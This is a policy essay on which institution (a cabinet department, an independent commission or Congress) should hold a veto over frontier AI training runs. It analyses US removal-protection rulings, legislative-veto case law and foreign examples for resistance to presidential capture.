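LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes an AI bill from the summer will pass before the deadline. The provisions the article describes, including $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, appear to come from the sponsors' June draft. That draft would have written CAISI into law, according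 to a statement at the time from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The outline she published on 19 November would also keep stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

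Accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill's progress differ. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office called the legislation "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the full text was not yet public. Crowell & Moring write that the sponsors introduced the bill in both chambers that month.

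Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, by Lau and colleagues' count. Trump can still veto their bills. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A law limiting the president's powers over AI companies would need that much Republican support unless the president accepted it.

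### The arrangements already in place

For now the executive branch relies mostly on cooperation. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, developers who volunteer give the government information and let it use new systems before others can, but the government has no veto over training.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force",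 as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

An adviser without statutory powers can still greatly influence companies that fear export controls. Clayton's other job gives him access to classified information, and the president can dismiss him from it at will. No statute requires his new office to explain a request to a company or give it a hearing, so even a flawed section 8 would be an improvement in that respect.

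The European Commission, by contrast, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies that refuse up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market.

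EU treaties forbid European commissioners to take instructions from national governments. No prime minister can dismiss a commissioner, although the Commission's president can require one to resign and the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Commission has no army, so capturing it would do little to help someone planning a coup. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves the most dangerous government uses to national governments.

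### Speed, secrets and the president's telephone

The best argument for a cabinet department is that it can act within hours, because one official can read an intelligence report and order a data centre to stop work the same day. A department can also draw on specialists whom few new bodies could recruit quickly. The Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Energy Department runs laboratories that design nuclear weapons and operate some of the world's largest supercomputers. Both departments can handle classified evidence, which matters if a warning comes from a spy inside a company or a foreign government.

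A department with those advantages is also easy for the president to direct. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson and his deputy both resigned rather than comply. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening. The resignations caused an uproar that helped force Nixon from office, but they did not prevent the dismissal. If a president ordered a six-week halt to a rival company's training run, a similar uproar might come too late to help the company.

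Commerce's recent record gives further reason for caution. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but nobody has established that they did. In November Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board did so. A president willing to lobby a private company's board could easily lobby his own Secretary of Commerce about a training run.

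A cabinet department is well suited to ordering a short emergency halt, when speed and access to secret intelligence matter most. It is a poor choice for deciding month after month which companies may train frontier models, because those decisions are less urgent and give the president many more chances to interfere.

### Section 8 in a president's hands

Someone who captures the key can use it in four main ways: to refuse runs by companies they distrust, to approve only a loyal company's runs, to trade approval for favours, and to exempt the government's own projects. Section 8 hinders the first two much more than the last two.

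A president could use a provisional order to delay a company he distrusted, since the order needs little evidence and a court cannot promptly review it. Keeping the company out of the frontier for a year would be much harder, because the Secretary would have to publish findings, renew them every 90 days and defend them before a judge. Section 8 does not expressly require equal treatment of comparable models, but judges often find it arbitrary when an agency treats similar cases differently without explanation.

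Giving a loyal company a monopoly would be harder still. Other developers would not need approval, so the Secretary would have to issue a separate order against each of them and support each order with different facts. Under a permit law, the Secretary could block them by not acting on their applications.

Section 8 does much less to stop a president from trading permission for favours. Each order must list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company has met them. But the bargaining could happen earlier, when the company receives notice of a possible order and a chance to fix the problem. If the company agreed to give the president's staff special access, the Secretary could drop the matter. The committees might never hear about the deal, because Section 8 requires notice to Congress only once there is an order. Requiring the Secretary to send them every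 warning letter and any promises the company made in reply would make such a bargain riskier.

The Secretary could also use an order to benefit the government itself. The Secretary may restrict a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons", which is sensible when the danger comes from certain customers. But this power would also let the Secretary bar everyone except a few federal agencies, which would then have exclusive access if the company agreed to serve them. Officials would have to describe the order as a response to catastrophic risk, and a court could eventually test that claim.

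Section 8 offers almost no protection against the president's own AI projects. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and a president can usually get a legal opinion that an activity is lawful. An agency that trained a model itself might not count as a developer, because the bill covers only entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Even if it did, only the Secretary could order it to stop, and the president could dismiss the Secretary.

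## An independent commission as the holder

A president who can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce can control how the Secretary uses a veto over AI training. When Congress has wanted to limit the president's control over a power, it has usually given that power to a commission, a group of officials who decide by majority vote. Until June 2026, the members of many American commissions had removal protection, so the president could not dismiss them over their votes.

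### How a commission resists pressure

| Feature | Pressure it blocks |
|---|---|
| Several members with equal votes | Threatening or winning over a single decision-maker |
| Staggered terms | Replacing everyone after an election |
| A limit on members from one party | Filling every seat with loyalists and hiding decisions from the opposition |
| Removal only for stated causes | Dismissing a member over a vote |
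| Funding outside the annual budget | Threatening to cut the commission's money |
| Permanent expert staff | Replacing the people who write inconvenient reports |

The longer the members' terms, the longer a president must wait to appoint a majority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each June. A president who took office in January facing five hostile members would wait about two and a half years to fill a third seat and gain a majority. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president fills only two seats in four years unless governors leave early. These waits would be shorter if the president could dismiss members at will.

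No more than three of the NRC's five members may belong to the same party, which gives some of the president's opponents access to the commission's files. The other two members cannot outvote the majority, but they can publish a dissent. If the president's staff had bargained privately with an AI company over a permit, a minority commissioner would be well placed to notice.

The Federal Reserve sets its own budget. The NRC charges its licence holders fees that cover most of its costs, although Congress still has to approve its spending each year. An AI commission funded by fees from five or ten developers would be less vulnerable to pressure from the president's budget office but more dependent on those companies.

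### How removal protection ended

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They overruled a precedent Congress had relied on for more than 90 years.

That precedent arose from Franklin Roosevelt's dismissal of William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt cited none of these grounds. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts, by investigating, reporting and deciding cases, and therefore used none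 of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

The Court began to narrow this exception long before abolishing it. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It held that presidents can generally dismiss executive officials at will, but recognised exceptions for some lower-ranking officers and for expert commissions. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the Bureau into a commission. A legislator who wanted an independent AI regulator then had good reason to choose a commission.

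In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court's majority on 29 June 2026, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who needs subordinates to use it and cannot answer for those he cannot dismiss. He relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which he read as settling that the power of removal belongs to the president. He concluded that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues for penalties.

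An AI compute commission would set thresholds, rule on applications and punish companies that trained without consent. Those tasks seem at least as executive as the FTC's. In *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), DLA Piper reads the decision as letting presidents dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and leaves the matter to Congress. She also explained why a commission's other features depend on removal protection. A president can defeat a party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end a long term at any time. With enough dismissals, he could reduce a commission to its chair. When she wrote, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans. Trump has also dismissed Democratic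 members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

### What Congress could still protect

The majority left room for bodies that use no executive power. Congress may still create an independent agency to help with its own work, and Roberts cited an earlier case that counted some investigating and reporting as such work. A protected commission could probably study frontier training and publish warnings that a president would prefer to suppress, but it could not refuse consent to a training run. Even forcing a company to open its data centre to inspectors might count as executive power.

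The Court also declined to decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all but one part of the majority opinion, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes. He did not join the part that leaves these possibilities open, so only five justices endorsed it.

Congress could try giving a new AI commission removal protection anyway, but this might end up giving the president a veto over AI training that Congress had meant to keep from him. In earlier cases the Court struck down the protection and left the rest of the agency intact, and it could do the same here. Congress could guard against this by stating in the law that the veto lapses if a court strikes down the protection. But the public would then lose its safeguard against the companies, so legislators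 would have to decide whether they worried more about a president who held the veto or about companies that faced none.

Congress would find it hard to correct a mistake. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that Congress can give away a power by simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because a president can veto the repeal. He wants courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. A statute that let a commission refuse any run "in the public interest" would be vulnerable to a challenge on those grounds. One that named particular dangers and the evidence required would be safer and would give a president fewer excuses.

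### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The U.S. Supreme Court also issued its ruling in *Trump v. Cook* on 29 June 2026. On 20 August 2025, a federal housing official had publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Trump announced her dismissal five days later. The law required him to have cause, and he said the allegation was sufficient.

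The Court refused, by five votes to four, to let the dismissal take effect while Cook's lawsuit continued. The majority held that Trump should first have explained the evidence to her and given her a way to respond and a deadline. His social media post saying she must resign did not meet this requirement. The cause must also be substantial, since a president could otherwise use any past misstep as a pretext. The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump can still try again with the proper procedure.

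Roberts wrote both majority opinions on 29 June, and he distinguished the Federal Reserve mainly by its history. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders. A second bank followed in 1816, and presidents could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political interference would destroy confidence in the currency. In Roberts's view, the Federal Reserve continues this tradition, with its own budget and 12 privately owned regional banks.

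The argument for extending the exception to AI would be that presidents face the same temptation there. A president can gain in the short term by cutting interest rates before an election, and could gain far more by choosing who trains the most capable AI. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to bodies that influence monetary policy.

The Court is unlikely to accept this argument, because the exception rests on a particular tradition, and no founding-era body licensed anything much like private computing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose vote the majority needed, called the tradition of independent central banking the most important constitutional consideration. Congress could give a commission the Federal Reserve's long terms and separate budget, but the commission would still lack a history going back to 1791. If Congress also copied the Federal Reserve's private ownership,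 AI companies would own a share in their own regulator.

Congress could not solve the problem by giving the veto to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts warned that the ruling did not extend to any new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Control over AI training would almost certainly count as such a power.

### Licensing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest American model for a commission with a veto. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may build or operate a commercial reactor without a licence. Staff first check that an application is complete. Engineers then question the company about its design and publish a safety evaluation, and a committee of outside experts gives its own opinion. People whose interests the reactor would affect can ask for a hearing before a licensing board. The commissioners then vote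 on whether to authorise construction. Inspectors work at every operating plant, and the NRC can order one to shut down.

In March 2008 a group led by Southern Company applied to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved them in February 2012 by four votes to one. Gregory Jaczko, whom President Obama had made chairman, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the reactors would incorporate lessons from the Fukushima disaster. A cabinet secretary with sole power over licensing could have blocked the reactors on the same grounds.

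A review lasting almost four years would be useless for an AI training run that takes about three months. However, the NRC can also certify a standard reactor design in advance, so that it does not have to re-examine the whole design each time somebody applies to build one. A compute commission could similarly approve a developer's security and testing arrangements once, then review only what was new about each run. But nobody can predict a model's abilities before training as precisely as engineers can calculate how a reactor's cooling system should behave before anyone builds it.

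On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had acted without cause. The NRC's statute permits dismissal on the same three grounds as the FTC's, so the reasoning in *Slaughter* appears to cover it, and Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The White House said organisations work better when their leaders share the same goals, but a commission's party limit exists partly to prevent that.

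No public evidence connects Hanson's dismissal to a particular licence. It came three weeks after Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Faster licensing is a legitimate goal, and Congress had passed a bipartisan law to speed it up in 2024. But the remaining commissioners now had to rewrite safety rules to the president's deadline after seeing a colleague dismissed for no stated reason.

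The White House can also influence the rules directly. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews important draft rules before an agency can issue them. In February 2025 Trump extended this review to many independent agencies. It covers general rules but not individual licences, which the commissioners decide.

A president who controlled the rules for AI training might be able to favor a loyal company without contacting anyone about an application. As under the Sanders-Casar permit bill, a threshold set just above that company's planned training run would require consent only for rivals' larger runs.

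### What still restrains a president

A president can replace commissioners who lack removal protection, but the new majority must still follow the statute, address the evidence in the file and publish its reasons. If the staff's report found a run safe and the commission refused it without a good explanation, a court could overturn the refusal. Court review protects companies against wrongful refusal better than it protects the public against wrongful approval, because a company that gets its permit has no reason to sue. A statute could let competitors and public-interest groups challenge approvals, as the NRC's hearings allow some outsiders to do.

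Senate confirmation restrains a president more in filling seats on a commission than in filling posts in a department. When a cabinet secretary leaves, the president can usually name one of certain existing officials as an acting replacement. The federal law on vacancies does not allow this for members of most independent commissions, so a seat stays empty until the Senate confirms somebody. The president can still gain a majority by dismissing opponents, provided enough members remain for the commission to act.

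The quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act, therefore matters a great deal. The National Labor Relations Board needs three, and it could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox and left it with two. Congress could require an AI commission's quorum to include members of at least two parties. Under a licensing law, a president who dismissed all his opponents would then also stop the runs of any company he favoured. The rule would not deter him if the law only allowed the commission to issue stop orders. A court might also see the rule as indirect removal protection.

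Civil servants are harder to dismiss than commissioners, and they write the technical reports that a court will read. But Gorsuch notes that the administration has moved to strip this protection from tens of thousands of additional positions it considers policy-related. Sotomayor fears that the majority's reasoning could eventually extend to the whole civil service, since ordinary officials use executive power too. An AI commission would be especially exposed because it would need a small number of specialists, most of whom a president could replace quickly.

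Custom can protect an agency even when the law does not. Gorsuch observes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and the Federal Election Commission had generally been independent in practice, though neither ever had formal removal protection. Presidents left their members alone partly because everyone assumed they had to, an assumption nobody will make about a new commission after *Slaughter*.

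A commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is still somewhat harder to direct than a department. Several people have to vote, some may come from the other party until the president dismisses them, and each dismissal attracts attention. These obstacles would slow a president who was trading approvals for favours, but would do much less to stop one prepared to dismiss the minority members at the outset, as Trump did at the FTC.

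### Legal independence in other countries

France's nuclear safety authority shows what removal protection can achieve. Five commissioners serve six-year terms that the government cannot renew, so they have no reason to seek reappointment by pleasing it. The president chooses three, and the heads of the two parliamentary chambers choose one each. No minister can dismiss them over a policy disagreement. In October 2016 the authority ordered Électricité de France to shut down five reactors for inspection because the steel in their steam generators might have been too brittle. It did so even though the French state owned most of the company and winter was approaching. The French model is less complete as a veto because the government authorises the creation of a new plant after hearing the authority's opinion, although the plant cannot start operating without the authority's consent.

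European Union law also protects some regulators, but the courts can take too long to enforce it. At the end of 2011 Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, almost three years before his term was due to end, and gave his work to a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law, but Jóri did not get the job back. A delay of more than two years would give a government plenty of time to influence one generation of AI models.

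In Turkey, legal independence failed more completely. The central bank had statutory autonomy in setting interest rates, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed its governor, Murat Çetinkaya, in July 2019 and said afterwards that Çetinkaya had refused to cut rates. In March 2021 he dismissed another governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised them. The bank later cut rates while prices were rising, and official annual inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. The bank remained autonomous in law throughout, but its governors knew that their predecessors had been dismissed.

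In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 features, including the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. They compared these scores with inflation between 1950 and 1989. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better than the law did. The comparison cannot prove that independence lowered inflation, since a public that dislikes inflation may also demand an independent bank.

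The results for other regulators are less encouraging. Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), a comparison of western European agencies, found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments to over 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013, and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get posts at agencies with greater legal independence. This is probably because ministers take more care to appoint an ally when they cannot later dismiss the official. An ally may still act independently once in office, but appointment records cannot show this.

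These studies concern ordinary political influence, mostly in democracies where governments obey the courts. A president preparing a self-coup would press harder than the ministers in Ennser-Jedenastik's data. The findings still suggest that an AI commission needs protection from political influence over appointments as well as removals. Dividing appointments among several officials, as France does, would help, but the US Constitution does not let congressional leaders appoint people who exercise executive power.

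### The case against commissioners nobody can dismiss

The justices who ended removal protection made a democratic argument as well as a historical one. Roberts wrote that voters know whom to blame when a president controls the people who carry out the law. A commissioner with removal protection does not answer to voters, and if they elect a president who promises a different policy, they may wait years for the commission to change. In a Pacific Legal Foundation commentary, *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Caruso (2026) complains that protected commissioners could make policy and punish people with "no meaningful check on their power". Roberts added that an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

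Commissioners may not be neutral experts. Gorsuch recalls that Humphrey got his FTC seat largely through loyalty to the Republican Party and had close connections with lumber companies to which an FTC investigation had brought bad publicity. The statute made him hard to dismiss. If an AI company won over three of five protected commissioners, a president who saw the danger might have to wait years for their terms to end, because sympathy for an industry does not count as neglect of duty and bribery is hard to prove.

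Sotomayor replied that presidents had considerable influence over protected commissions. They often chose the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss members who failed to do their jobs. The FTC's priorities had changed noticeably from one president to the next. The courts could also overturn unlawful decisions, so Caruso's description is exaggerated.

The democratic argument is strong for most regulation but much weaker for a veto meant partly to stop the president from seizing power. Voters can punish a president who misuses the veto only if he still holds fair elections, and a successful self-coup could end those. If the commission answered to the president, he would control a safeguard that is supposed to restrain him, among others.

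Gorsuch voted with the majority but saw a related danger. A business might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but a president can now coordinate several. An AI developer that resisted pressure over its training permit could face an FTC investigation of its products and a dispute with the Securities and Exchange Commission over its accounts. Before *Slaughter*, a president would have needed the cooperation of commissioners he could not dismiss.

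## A legislature or its committees as the holder

A legislature, or one of its committees, is an obvious alternative holder for a veto over AI training. A president can now dismiss most commissioners who vote against his wishes, but not members of Congress, who answer to their own voters and some of whom belong to parties that want to defeat him at the next election. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court has ruled out the simplest way to give the legislature such a veto.

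### How a committee veto would work

Suppose a law gave the veto to a committee of 18 legislators, ten from the larger party and eight from the smaller. A developer planning a run above 10^26 operations might notify the committee and submit its safety case on 1 March. Government testers and intelligence officials would brief the members in a secure room by 10 March, and the company would answer questions there too. The committee would have until 31 March to hold a recorded vote.

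The law would also have to specify what happens if the committee never votes. The chair could keep an application off the agenda to help a favoured company if inaction counted as consent, or to block that company's rivals if it counted as refusal. A rule letting any four members force a vote would remove much of this power, though the committee would also need a low quorum so that members could not prevent a vote by staying away.

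To get approval for a loyal company, a president would need ten votes on this committee instead of the agreement of one cabinet secretary. The eight opposition members could not outvote the majority, but they would read the same files and could tell the public if the reasons given looked false.

This protection fails when the majority is disciplined and loyal to the president. South Korea's assembly could reject martial law in 2024 partly because the opposition controlled it. Party leaders also decide who sits on committees. In January 2025, US House Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's home in Florida, but Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision.

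Requiring a two-thirds vote to approve a run would help, because 12 of the 18 members would have to agree and at least two of them would come from the opposition. But any seven members could then block a run, and they might demand favours for letting it go ahead.

### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

Between 1932 and 1975, the U.S. Congress wrote 295 veto procedures into 196 statutes. These let legislators cancel an official's decision without passing a new law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that such a veto by one house was unconstitutional.

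Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, had overstayed his American visa. In 1974 an immigration judge let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. Either house of Congress could reverse that decision until the end of its next session. In December 1975, three days before the deadline, the House voted to deport him and five others. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, held no debate and took no recorded vote. They relied on a subcommittee chairman's statement that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and found that these six did not meet the legal requirements.

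Under the Constitution, both houses must pass a bill and present it to the president, who can sign or veto it. The Court reasoned that the House had to follow this procedure because it had changed the "legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress, which amounted to legislating. The Constitution lists the occasions when one house can act alone, such as when the Senate confirms an appointment, and overruling an official is not among them. Justice Byron White's dissent defended the legislative veto as a useful political invention, but the majority answered that usefulness did not make it constitutional. Refusing a company permission to train a model would also change its legal rights, so courts would almost certainly strike down a veto held by one house or a committee.

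In 1986 Congress agreed to transfer control of two federally owned airports near Washington to a regional authority created by Virginia and the District of Columbia. In return, the authority had to accept a review board of nine members of Congress, who could veto its budget, regulations and building plans. The law described the members as serving "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users, but did not require them to use the airports.

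In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a board of members of Congress that could veto the airport authority's decisions. The Court reasoned that members of Congress could not hold this power if it was executive, and that if it was legislative, they had to use it by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. The board had not blocked the building plan that led to the lawsuit, but the Court held that the threat of a veto was enough to make the airport authority subservient.

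Congress therefore cannot put its own members on an AI licensing board with a veto. It probably could not do so even by making such a board a condition of leasing federal land for data centres, since the Court rejected a similar argument about the airports.

As with removal protection, a court could strike down the safeguard and leave the rest of the law in force. In *Chadha* the Court removed the veto but left the attorney general's power intact. A department that shared control of training runs with a committee could likewise end up with sole control. The airports law guarded against this: if a court disabled the review board, the authority lost its power to take any decision that the board would have reviewed. A similar clause in an AI law would prevent the department from approving runs alone, but it would also halt every large run until Congress created a lawful check.

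### The powers Congress still has

Congress can control AI training through ordinary legislation, including joint resolutions, which go through the same process as bills. The most important question is whether a training run can proceed when Congress does nothing.

| Method | If Congress does nothing | Who can stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period, with a joint resolution to object | The run proceeds | Both houses with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both without it |
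| Approval by joint resolution | The run cannot start | Either house, or the president unless two-thirds of both houses override him |
| Expiring power to grant licences | All new licences stop | Either house, or the president unless overridden, by blocking renewal |
| Annual funding | The government cannot pay for its own runs | Either house, or the president unless overridden, by blocking the money |

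Under the bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the existing threshold of 10^26 operations would apply until Congress approved the change by joint resolution. Either house could therefore stop a president from changing the threshold to exempt a loyal company. But the threshold would also stay in place if Congress was too busy or divided to update it, even as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

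Congress could also require a joint resolution for each training run. It once approved deportation cases individually. A 1948 law let the attorney general cancel a deportation only if both houses approved, and a year later a House committee called the system "not workable" because it produced thousands of cases. AI would produce far fewer, perhaps 5 to 20 large runs a year, but requiring approval for every later modification would again give Congress too many cases.

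Requiring approval by joint resolution would stop a president from approving a loyal company's run on his own, but it would also let him veto approvals for its rivals. Congress could reduce this danger by putting several companies' runs in one resolution. The president cannot veto part of a resolution, so he would have to accept all the runs or reject them all, including the loyal company's.

A waiting period, often called "report and wait", is weaker than a veto. Officials tell Congress what they intend to approve, then wait while Congress decides whether to pass a law against it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted such an arrangement for court rules in 1941. In 1973 Congress used its waiting period to suspend proposed rules of evidence for federal courts, and in 1975 it enacted its own version. For a training run, the wait would mainly give legislators, journalists and rivals time to object.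 A 30-day wait could cost a developer with $10 billion of idle chips about $165 million, so developers should be able to apply while still preparing a run.

Congress can also make an official's powers expire. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which is too long to restrain a president serving a four-year term. If the power to grant licences expired every year, either house could end it sooner by refusing to renew it. The law would have to specify whether the licence requirement expired too. If it did, companies could train whatever they liked, but if it remained, nobody could grant licences and all new training runs would stop. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves a similar uncertainty, because it ends the programme without expressly ending the ban on deploying advanced systems outside it.

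Control over funding is most useful against the government's own projects. Congress could forbid officials from spending public money on a frontier training run unless it had approved that run by name. A private developer that pays for its own training does not need an appropriation, so the same rule would not stop it.

### Arms sales and the president's veto

American law already uses a waiting period for large arms sales. The administration must notify Congress and then wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other partners. Congress could once block a sale by a vote of both houses, without the president's approval. In 1986, after *Chadha*, it changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

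In 1986 both houses of Congress voted to stop a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of two-thirds. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency and skipped the waiting period for 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against them, and Trump vetoed all three. No override attempt in the Senate received more than 46 votes. As of 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution.

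Congress has had more influence through custom. Before formally notifying Congress of an arms sale, the State Department normally consults the leading members of both parties on two committees, and any of them can ask it to hold the sale. But no statute requires the department to comply. In February 2025 it went ahead with arms sales to Israel despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

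A similar rule for AI would do little against a president determined to help a loyal company. Even if his opponents passed a resolution against the company's training run, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. An emergency exception that let officials start a run without notice would weaken the rule further. Officials will rarely need to start a run within hours, though they may need to stop a dangerous one that quickly.

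### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, Congress created a much stronger committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the country's nuclear programme. Each house supplied nine members, with no more than five from the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) examined whether Congress should copy the committee to oversee intelligence. It reports that scholars considered the joint committee perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress.

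Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drew much of its power from information. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members learned of plans before officials had settled them. The committee employed about 20 staff at a time, while the general limit for a standing committee in 1946 was ten. From 1951 the commission also had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them, beginning with plans to share secret nuclear data with other countries. The committee rarely needed to block anything, because officials usually negotiated with it first. Supporters credited it with pushing through the hydrogen bomb, the first nuclear submarine and most of the civilian nuclear power programme.

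Members of the US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shared a belief in nuclear power. Senator Stuart Symington joined in 1971 and was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then other committees were taking over parts of its work as concern about safety and the spread of nuclear weapons grew. Congress abolished the committee by statute in 1977.

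The committee's secrecy made its bias harder to correct. Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were. Other legislators usually accepted the joint committee's recommendations because they knew too little to challenge them. An AI committee with exclusive access to training plans could become similarly biased toward developers, especially if its members came from states with large data centres.

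The Congressional Research Service notes that control of the House and Senate was never split between the parties during the committee's life. Nobody knows whether the committee would have stayed united under split control. Congress could recreate the committee's staff and access to information today, but *Chadha* would prevent it from recreating the veto. The study suggests that Congress could gain similar influence through the instructions it attaches to spending bills, which agencies have reason to follow because they need money again the next year.

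### Germany's votes on military deployments

The German constitution allows parliament to hold a kind of veto over the executive that the American constitution prohibits. In July 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs consent from the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament, before it sends troops on an armed operation. A simple majority is enough. Under a 2005 law, the government submits a mandate that states the mission, area, duration and maximum number of troops. The Bundestag can accept or reject the mandate but cannot amend it, and it can later withdraw its consent.

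Under the same law, a minor deployment goes ahead without a debate unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members ask for one within seven days. In immediate danger, the government can send troops without prior consent, but it must ask for consent without delay and bring them home if the Bundestag refuses.

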